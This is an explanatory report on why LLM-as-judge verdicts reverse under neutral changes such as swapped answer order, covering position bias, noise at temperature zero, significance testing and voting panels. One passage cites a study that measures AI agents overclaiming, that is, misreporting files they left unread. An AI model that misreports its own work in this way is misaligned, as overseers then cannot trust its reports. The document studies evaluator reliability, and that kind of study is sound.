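# When an automated evaluator's verdict reverses under small input changes

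## What counts as a reversed verdict?

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a system that scores, compares or classifies the outputs of other AI systems. Most judges today are large language models working from written grading instructions. They mark answers on benchmarks, decide in safety tests whether a model has complied with a harmful request, and supply the feedback used to train other models. Human raters used to do this work at a much higher cost. But a judge that prefers answer X to answer Y may prefer Y once the two answers trade places or the layout of the text changes, although neither answer has become better or worse. How often this happens depends a good deal on what counts as a reversal.

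### Kinds of judge and forms of judgment

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given the material to assess and a rubric, the written criteria it should apply. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the evaluation as whatever the model generates from the input joined to its context, which is usually a prompt template. So anything in the template, not just the answer being assessed, can in principle affect the result.

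A reward model works without a rubric. It is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text, and it learns from human preferences to give the preferred answer the higher number. An operator can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data (*JudgeStealer*, 2026). A trained classifier assigns each output to one of a few fixed classes, such as harmful and harmless, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. These types can overlap. Typed decision models, studied in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), take instructions as a prompted judge does but return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text.

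Judgments come in two main forms. In a pairwise judgment, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some prompts force a choice, some allow a tie, and some separate a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. In a pointwise judgment, the judge grades one answer on its own, often from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which did much to establish the use of language models as judges, describes both forms and a weakness of each. In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers.

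The choice between pairwise and pointwise judgment tends to depend on the use. Pairwise judgment is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), and pointwise scoring matters more for reward modelling, grading against a rubric and feedback to students. One can also turn pointwise scores into a pairwise verdict by naming the higher-scoring answer the winner. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this to compare pointwise judges with human choices.

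### Reversals and mere shifts

A reversal, which many papers call a flip, is a change of verdict to the opposite side. In a pairwise judgment, this means that the other answer wins, and in a classification, that the class changes. A single pointwise score has no opposite side, so a reversal in pointwise scoring requires two answers, where X scores above Y before the input changes and Y scores above X afterward. The reversal rate is the share of items whose verdict reverses between two specified conditions.

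A score or probability can change a lot without reversing the verdict. If a classifier flags an output as harmful when its score exceeds 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 leaves the verdict unchanged, while a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses it. Shifts without reversals seem to be common. Under four of the changes that Lukassen and colleagues tried, a typical typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10, and verdicts reversed about as often. Such shifts don't affect a leaderboard that only counts wins, but they do affect training that uses the number itself as a reward.

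Some shifts in score cancel out when one judge marks everything. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for severity, a judge's general tendency to mark high or low. Severity doesn't change the order of X and Y when the same judge grades both, but it can when a severe judge grades X and a lenient one grades Y, even if neither text has changed.

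Papers differ on whether a change between a win and a tie counts as a reversal. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) treats a pair as inconsistent when the judge selects the same displayed position in both orders, which means its preference switches from one response to the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts every pair whose verdict after the swap is not the exact inverse of the verdict before it, so a win that turns into a tie also counts. On the same set of verdicts, the second rule always gives a figure at least as high as the first.

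*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" in yet another sense, to mean the share of repeated trials that fall outside the majority verdict. If a judge picks X in 43 of 50 trials and Y in 7, its flip rate is 14%, but two of those trials chosen at random disagree about 25% of the time. Anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check which quantity each paper reports.

A reversal is also not quite the same as an error. If one answer really is better, a reversal shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. Consistent verdicts are much weaker evidence that the judge is right, because it can make the same mistake both times.

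### Which changes are neutral?

A neutral change to the input is one that should not alter the verdict. The clearest example is swapping the order of two answers, since their wording stays the same. Other changes should alter the verdict, and a judge that doesn't respond to them is at fault. In one test that Lukassen and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, a language model had broken the reasoning in the better answer, making it the worse one, so they count unchanged verdicts as failures. A rule for how the verdicts before and after a change must relate, whether they should match or differ, is called a metamorphic relation. Testers can apply it without knowing the correct verdict.

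Some cases between these are open to dispute, such as a reversal caused by a fabricated citation. The benchmark treats the citation as irrelevant decoration, so any such reversal counts as a sign of bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested marked an answer down for such a citation, but they concede that this may be sound judgment, since the references were invented and some were implausible. A test with real citations would be needed to settle whether the penalty reflects bias or sound judgment.

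Changes in tone are even harder to classify. Rewriting a clear answer in a frightened voice may also make it less clear, which would justify a different verdict under a rubric that rewards clarity. When the judge stands in for a lay reader, tone may be part of the quality that the evaluation is meant to measure.

In ordinary life, a reliable author's name, or the news that 90% of people prefer answer Y, is some evidence of an answer's quality, but it becomes irrelevant when the task is to assess the text alone. Lukassen and colleagues make part of this explicit by instructing their judges to ignore the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants. It therefore seems best to treat neutrality as relative to a rubric. Anyone reporting a reversal rate for swapped answers needs little argument that quality stayed fixed, but anyone reporting a rate for changes of tone has to make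 that case.

### The margin model

A small model explains why a neutral change reverses some verdicts and leaves others alone. Let d be the quality gap between the first and the second answer as the judge measures it, positive when the first is better. Let b be a bonus for appearing first. The judge picks the first answer if

d + b > 0.

Now swap the answers. The gap becomes −d, while the bonus still goes to whichever answer stands first. The judge picks the new first answer if −d + b > 0, which is the same as d < b. For a positive bonus, the judge therefore picks the first position both times, and so reverses its verdict, exactly when d lies between −b and b. In other words, the verdict reverses when the size of the gap is smaller than the bonus. (A judge that favours second place has a negative b, and the same result holds for its size.)

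Suppose the bonus b is 0.2 and the gap d is spread evenly from −1 to 1. A pair with d = 0.5 has a sum of 0.7 in the original order, so the first answer wins. After the swap the sum is −0.3, so the judge picks the answer in second place, which is the same answer as before. With d = 0.1 the sums are 0.3 and 0.1. Both are positive, so the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and the verdict reverses. This happens whenever d lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which covers 20% of pairs. The other 80% get the same verdict in both orders, even though the judge applies the same bonus to them. If the judge reads each pair in only one order, it picks the worse answer when d lies between −0.2 and 0. That is 10% of pairs, half the reversal rate.

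The margin is how strongly the judge favours one side before the neutral change, which here is the absolute value of d + b. A swap moves the bonus from one answer to the other, so it shifts the balance by 2b, or 0.4 in the example. Any neutral change reverses the verdict if it pushes against the current winner by more than the margin. Otherwise, only the score shifts. With pointwise scores, adding 0.3 to the lower score reverses the order only if the gap was less than 0.3.

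Judges' verdicts also vary between identical runs. We can model this with a noise term u that takes a new random value at each run, so that the judge picks the first answer if d + b + u > 0. If b is zero and u is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2, pairs with a gap larger than 0.2 get the same verdict every time. The verdict can change for closer pairs, and at d = 0 both verdicts are equally likely. Two identical runs disagree on about 7% of all pairs in the example. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured about 5% disagreement between identical runs on two real benchmarks.

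Noise and bonus can both reverse verdicts on close pairs, but repeating the same question many times averages out the noise, u, and leaves the bonus, b, unchanged. Katoch and colleagues therefore object to leaderboards that try to correct bias with more comparisons, because the confidence interval narrows around a biased estimate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out the extreme case in *Reliability without Validity*, where a judge that always favours the same position is perfectly repeatable.

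Models of this shape are much older than language models. *DIAL* (2026) traces them to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their strengths, and to later work, from 1977, that added the effect of order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use a version that, leaving out its terms for length and model family, reads

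P(first answer wins) = σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the competing systems, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its position effect. This is the threshold rule with logistic noise. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a β of about 2.2, so the second answer needs an advantage of about 2.2 on this scale to have an even chance of being picked.

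Comparisons can reveal β because we can swap the order of two answers without changing the answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's preference for long answers from real differences in quality, because swapping the order doesn't change an answer's length.

### Reading a reversal rate

In this model, the reversal rate depends on both the judge and the set of pairs. With b still at 0.2, half of all pairs reverse if the gaps are drawn from −0.4 to 0.4, but 10% reverse if they are drawn from −2 to 2. A judge with half the bias (b = 0.1) would reverse on 25% of the narrower set, and so would look worse than the more biased judge did on the original set.

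Real judges show the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from three other models, in both orders, using the same prompt throughout. Its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of pairs when the opponent was Claude-v1, on 73.8% when it was Vicuna-13B, and on 98.8% when it was LLaMA-13B, a far weaker model.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, also found that consistency rises with the quality gap. However, they estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted inconsistent pairs as ties, so part of the relationship is built into the measure. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by taking the gaps from human ratings. On a set of school texts, their GPT-5.4-mini judge kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 96% in the quarter with the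 largest. Reversal rates therefore depend on which pairs are tested. Yagubyan, for instance, chose answers of similar quality and describes the design as a stress test, so its reversal rates should be higher than those from an ordinary mix of answers.

The model is still a simplification. Brocai and Becker found some inconsistency even among distant pairs, which they attributed to judges treating some texts as close when people rank them far apart. The relevant d is therefore the judge's own, which may differ from anyone else's. The push from a neutral change can also be large or vary. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9, much as the model predicts. But an emotional tone or a fake citation in the better answer also reversed confident verdicts.

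## How often does a verdict change when the same question is asked again?

A tester has to run the judge a second time to see whether a change to the input reverses its verdict, but the second verdict may differ even when the input is identical. The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts reverse between runs on identical input. If 5% of verdicts reverse on repetition alone, a 6% reversal rate after a layout change is little evidence that layout matters, but a 20% rate, over enough items, would be hard to attribute to chance.

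### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan's study of repeated judgments covers 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, maths, writing and ethics. Each task comes with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared every pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer on its own 50 times. Both ran at the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). Yagubyan found that, on average, 13.6% of a question's pairwise verdicts differed from the majority verdict.

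Verdicts on most questions were steadier than that. The median share of verdicts that differed from the most common one was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of questions got the same verdict in all 50 trials. On 28% of questions, though, the share was more than 20%. The highest share, 56%, came from a reasoning question. It could exceed 50% because GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts were split three ways, between the two answers and a tie.

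These figures mix chance with position bias, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers across trials. When verdicts are counted by which answer won, a judge that always picked the first answer shown would split its verdicts about evenly and appear random, even though it was completely consistent. The two answers were also closely matched, which pushes the figures up further.

Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on 10 of the tasks, with 20 trials per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge, or 25%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The two prompts differ in more than wording, since the second tells the judge to think step by step and the first asks only for a label.

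When the same judges scored each answer separately, the mean gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can produce a winner when there is no real difference in quality.

That may happen, but these numbers don't establish it. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two 50-trial averages has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 is three times that. The overall test can also miss differences that favour one model on some questions and the other on the rest. Scores that average 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 leave little room to separate two good answers, and the prompt allowed a tie. The scores do support the narrower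 warning that one 9 against one 8 is weak evidence of a real difference, because noise alone gives the difference between two single scores a standard deviation of about 0.85 points.

### Two measures with the same name

Yagubyan calls the minority share a flip rate, while *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses that term for the chance that two runs differ. If a judge gives its less common verdict with probability m, and only two verdicts are possible, two independent runs differ with probability

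2m(1 − m),

since either run can be the odd one out. For the 86/14 split described earlier, this gives 24%, or 25% if the two runs come from a finite set of 50 trials.

The formula works for a single question but not for a minority share averaged over many questions. If every question splits 86/14, the mean minority share is 14% and two runs disagree on 24% of questions. If 28% of questions split evenly and the rest never vary, the mean minority share is still 14%, but two runs disagree on only 14% of questions. Applying the formula to each question in Yagubyan's tables and averaging the results gives about 18% disagreement for both judges, which is the figure to compare with studies that use the second measure.

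### The floor at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always takes the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but in practice they often don't. Yagubyan repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero, and the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers. Position bias could also contribute if the order of the answers still varied, as it did in the main trials. On one question the verdicts split evenly, as they would if the judge always picked the same position.

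*Pinned and Still Unstable* kept the order of the candidate answers fixed, so its figures include no order effect. It ran each of four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts, including changes between a win and a tie, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 12.5% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. On those comparisons, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

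The variation in outputs starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. A user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores from one call to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a common explanation, that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since the usual routines give exactly the same result whenever the whole batch of requests is the same.

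Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds to finish a job that normally took 26.

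The margin between candidate tokens matters here too. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) made 32,640 next-token predictions with a small Qwen model, first processing each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%, and in every case the two leading candidates were almost tied. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing. Such rare changes can still matter for a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, because each later token depends on the ones before it. In one of their tests, 53.8% of a model's written solutions to maths problems differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. Most such differences probably don't change a verdict, but some will when the comparison is close. Batching is therefore a likely cause of the reversals in *Pinned and Still Unstable*,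 although that study did not isolate a cause.

The noise floor, or how often a verdict changes when an identical prompt is repeated, differs between judges, tasks and ways of running the same model. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, repeated identical prompts with 25 judges on four tasks. A judge's agreement with itself ranged from 63% to 100%, and was at least 99% in about a third of the combinations of judge and task. All the judges ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its rating on 99.8% of items through direct calls, but on only 68.4% through an agent program that supplied the items in batches of fifty. A noise floor measured in one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

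Other recent measurements cover a similar range. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 transcripts eight times each to decide whether an AI agent had admitted to leaving files unread. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1% of transcripts, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Verdicts were less stable in Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), where 21.2% of Arena-Hard outcomes changed when a GPT-4.1 judge ran again at temperature zero.

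*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five runs of Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities, on the same set of answers to chemistry questions. About 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and in every case the average probability was within 0.1 of one half. For Luna, a language-model judge in the same study, repeated scores matched on 71 of 82 items with graded scores.

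### Telling an effect from noise

Suppose a tester adds a citation to answer X in a set of pairs and wants to know whether it attracts verdicts. The tester has the judge compare every pair with and without the citation, and then counts the verdicts that reversed. Say 20 moved toward X and 5 moved away from it. If the citation had no effect, all of these reversals would come from noise, and noise is as likely to move a verdict one way as the other. The 25 reversals would then behave like 25 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, is

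p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004,

where C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 25. This calculation is McNemar's exact test.

Pairs whose verdict stayed the same don't enter the test, but the effect size depends on them. A net gain of 15 verdicts for X is 30% of 50 pairs but only 3% of 500, with the same p-value in both cases. The tester must also choose the pairs without regard to the first verdict. If the set includes only pairs where the judge first picked Y, every reversal goes toward X, and noise alone will look like a strong effect. The same problem arises when a tester starts from the items a judge got right and counts how many it then gets wrong.

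McNemar's test in this form detects only effects with a consistent direction. A change that moved 20 verdicts toward X and 20 away would give a p-value of 1, even if identical runs almost never disagreed. To detect such a change, the tester also needs to repeat the originals and record whether each pair's verdict reversed on repetition and whether it reversed after the change. If 30 pairs reversed only after the change and 10 only on repetition, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.002. The change then affects verdicts, but in different directions on different pairs.

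The test can also compare judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited four judges from the Qwen3 family and four from MiniMax, and asked whether each larger or newer model did better than the one before it. For each comparison, they counted the examples that only one of the two judges got right. They made 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one would appear significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are many tests. Only two differences remained significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 judge and the next one up.

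Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge every item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, and ran each instruction twice. For the 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, agreement across wordings was 18 percentage points lower than agreement between identical runs. Merging the ratings into high and low cut this gap to 7 points, so most of it came from the finer scale. On the three tasks with two possible answers, the gap was 3 to 6 points. Yagubyan's 25% has no baseline of identical runs, so an unknown part of it could be noise on evenly split questions.

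Subtracting agreement rates can make a noisy judge appear insensitive to the change. Suppose a judge picks X with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Averaged over the two wordings, runs with the same wording agree more often than runs with different wordings by (p − q)². If a judge with no noise reverses its verdict, p = 1 and q = 0, and agreement falls by 100 percentage points. If the probability goes from 0.6 to 0.4, agreement falls by only 4 points, although the wording changed the chance of picking X by 20 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any result where a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of items.

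### What voting can remove

Taking the majority of several runs makes a verdict more repeatable, but close questions need many more runs than lopsided ones. If a judge gives its usual verdict 86% of the time, the majority of three runs gives that verdict about 95% of the time. If it gives its usual verdict only 52% of the time, the majority gives that verdict about 55% of the time with eleven runs and about 61% with 51 runs.

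In Yagubyan's trials, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 votes on average to reach 95% agreement. For the 15 questions with the most variation, 15 votes were enough for 90%, but even 50 fell short of 95%. On questions like these, reporting a tie or the vote split would describe the judge better than naming a winner.

Voting across repeated runs gives the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong. If the order of the answers is randomised, the vote averages out position bias along with the noise, but it doesn't remove biases that push every run the same way, such as a preference for long answers.

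Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times at temperature 0.7 and found that voting across the samples improved accuracy only slightly. On a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the right answer 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting helped little because the errors were strongly correlated. On a scale from 0 (errors are independent) to 1 (votes are always right or wrong together), the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

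When one judge votes repeatedly on the same item, a high correlation between its errors means a low noise floor. If the judge has accuracy p and its errors have correlation ρ, two votes on the same item differ with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p = 0.463 and ρ = 0.95, that is about 2.5%. The judge makes nearly the same errors each time, so combining its votes can remove very little noise.

A panel of different models might do better, if the models made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The study expresses the panel's worth as an effective number of votes,

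k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. Kohli measured r at 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset the panel did worse than the best judge, by 77.7% to 84.2%. Identifying the best judge in advance requires examples with trusted answers, however, which many evaluations don't have.

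More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. For a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 votes. Their majority was still right on 93% of pairs because each judge was rarely wrong. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 votes on the same pairs but was right slightly less often (91.5%).

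Correlated votes also distort significance tests. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues checked such a test against one that counts each pair once, and in up to 28% of their comparisons, only the test that treated votes as independent gave a significant result. Repeated runs raise the same problem for McNemar's test, so each item should contribute one verdict per condition, such as the majority over an equal number of runs.

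## Does the order of two answers decide which one wins?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, among others, swapped the two answers shown to early model judges and found that many verdicts still favoured the same position, and so a different answer. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second, as Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) recount in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. Newer judges still show position bias. In tests from 2026, swapping the answers reversed 2% to 66% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the pairs of answers.

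### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with preferences from human experts, who could also call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. All the judges ran at temperature zero, usually with any built-in reasoning turned off or minimized.

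Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculating how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 0.5. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same company could differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The researchers also had 17 of the judges repeat identical comparisons three to five times. Their test–retest score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when runs agree only as often as expected by chance. The table gives results for seven judges.

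| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
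| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest scores above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10. Both can be true because repeated runs keep the answers in the same order, so a bonus for first place helps the same answer every time. Shi and colleagues had found a more extreme case in an older judge, Claude 3 Haiku. On the DevBench benchmark, it gave its most common verdict 90% of the time when they repeated a prompt, but it kept the same winner in only 23% of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers.

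### How opposite biases cancel

GPT-5.4-mini has one of the lowest bias figures in the table and one of the highest rates of changed verdicts. To see how this can happen, suppose that every verdict names a winner. Let p₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first place in both orders, and p₂ the share on which it picks the second place both times. These are exactly the pairs whose verdict reverses, so

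reversal rate = p₁ + p₂.

Each pair in p₁ gives the first place two wins out of two, each pair in p₂ gives it none, and every other pair gives it one. The share of verdicts that go to the first place is therefore

p₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)/2 = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2.

The reversal rate includes both bias toward the answer shown first and bias toward the answer shown second, but these biases offset each other in the first-place share. Suppose an evaluator judges each pair in both orders. If it picks whichever answer is shown first in 30% of pairs and whichever is shown second in another 30%, its verdict reverses for 60% of pairs, even though the first-place share is exactly 50%.

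Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) found almost this pattern in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*. In one set of 839 pairs, an unnamed model leaned toward the first answer in 30.3% and toward the second in 32.6%. The test was strict, since they counted a pair as consistent only if repeated runs in both orders all gave the same winner. But even if the model had followed position every time on the pairs where it leaned, it would still have picked the first answer about 49% of the time overall.

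Norman and colleagues' figures do not fit this identity. For Qwen 3 8B, a bias of 0.192 means that p₁ and p₂ differ by 0.384, so at least 38.4% of verdicts must reverse, but the reported rate is 18.9%. Ties might explain the mismatch, because a tie does not count as a win for the answer shown first. An unbiased judge that called 20% of pairs ties would pick the answer shown first only 40% of the time, and so would appear to have a bias of 0.10. The rates of changed verdicts are probably more reliable, and they support the same conclusion about Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts changed far more often after a swap than between identical runs.

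### Agreement with human labels

A judge can ignore position and still pick the wrong answer, so Norman and colleagues also compared verdicts with the benchmarks' own labels. Some matches will occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if judge and labeller each used their labels as often as they do now, but at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On RewardBench, where the better answer was equally likely to be in either place, pₑ is about 0.5. GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of the labels there, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88.

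On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Much of this gap probably comes from judges failing to match human ties, because Norman and colleagues' raw figure leaves out pairs that the human experts called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for a gap that large. With three labels used equally often, expected chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. They report 0.48.

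The judges' ranks by kappa also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places and its text gives 15. The listed kappas support 15.) These shifts are partly due to how close the scores were on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges fell between 0.376 and 0.511 and small differences set the order. Scores on JudgeBench ran from 0.271 to 0.875. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks.

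Llama's verdicts also became much more sensitive to order on JudgeBench, but that accounts for only part of its errors. If each reversal consists of one right and one wrong verdict, a 25.3% reversal rate lowers accuracy by about 13 points, averaged over the two orders. Llama missed the correct answer on about 34% of pairs. So on roughly a fifth of pairs it must have picked the wrong answer in both orders, and a swap test would not have detected these errors.

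### Lightly edited stories

In April 2026, Lech Mazur released the *LLM Position Bias Benchmark*, which tests judges on much closer pairs. Each of its 193 pairs contains two nearly identical versions of the same short story, one edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other by GPT-5.4 in response to the same request. Twenty-seven judges compared every pair in both orders without seeing the edit request. They rated both stories from 1 to 7, then chose a winner, a tie or too little information. Mazur calculated the reversal rate only from pairs for which a judge chose a winner both times.

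The median judge reversed its verdict on 44.8% of these pairs. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning had the highest reversal rate, at 66.3%. Averaged over all judges, the story shown first won 63.3% of the time and was rated 0.26 points higher than it otherwise would have been. (The 44.8% is a median and the 63.3% is a mean, so they can't be used together in the identity.) Mistral Large 3 instead leaned toward the second story.

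Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, 19.8%, but it named a winner in both orders for only 54.9% of pairs. The rate covers only those pairs, so its reversals make up about 11% of all pairs. Nearly a third of its verdicts were ties. A judge can thus have a low reversal rate because it often calls a tie. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had low reversal rates and gave clear verdicts on most pairs.

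GPT-5.4 reverses 66% of its verdicts on Mazur's story pairs but changes only 11% on MT-Bench. The main reason is probably that the stories are closer in quality. In the margin model, with evenly spread quality gaps, the same position bonus would produce both figures if the gaps between the stories were about six times smaller than those between MT-Bench answers. The studies also differ in method. Norman and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and counted changes between a win and a tie, whereas Mazur left out every pair with a tie. Norman and colleagues also report a position bias of 0.083 for GPT-5.4, which isn't comparable with Mazur's 66% because it measures how far the model leans toward one position, not how often its verdicts reverse.

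Mazur's figures come from one kind of text and one pair of editing models, so they don't give a typical rate for pairwise judging. The test also didn't compare the judges with human readers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies that contain advertising. Swapping the order of the replies changed a mean of 31.4% of verdicts, including changes to or from a tie, and no judge averaged below 24.4%. The rate can be much higher for small models. On 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, it was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

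### Order matters most when the choice is hard

Labruna and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty directly. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with one right and one wrong answer, and compared accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, order changed accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points for four of the models and by 9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the passage, the gap grew to between 3 and 15 points for those four models and to 37 for Llama, although many of Llama's replies in that condition were unusable.

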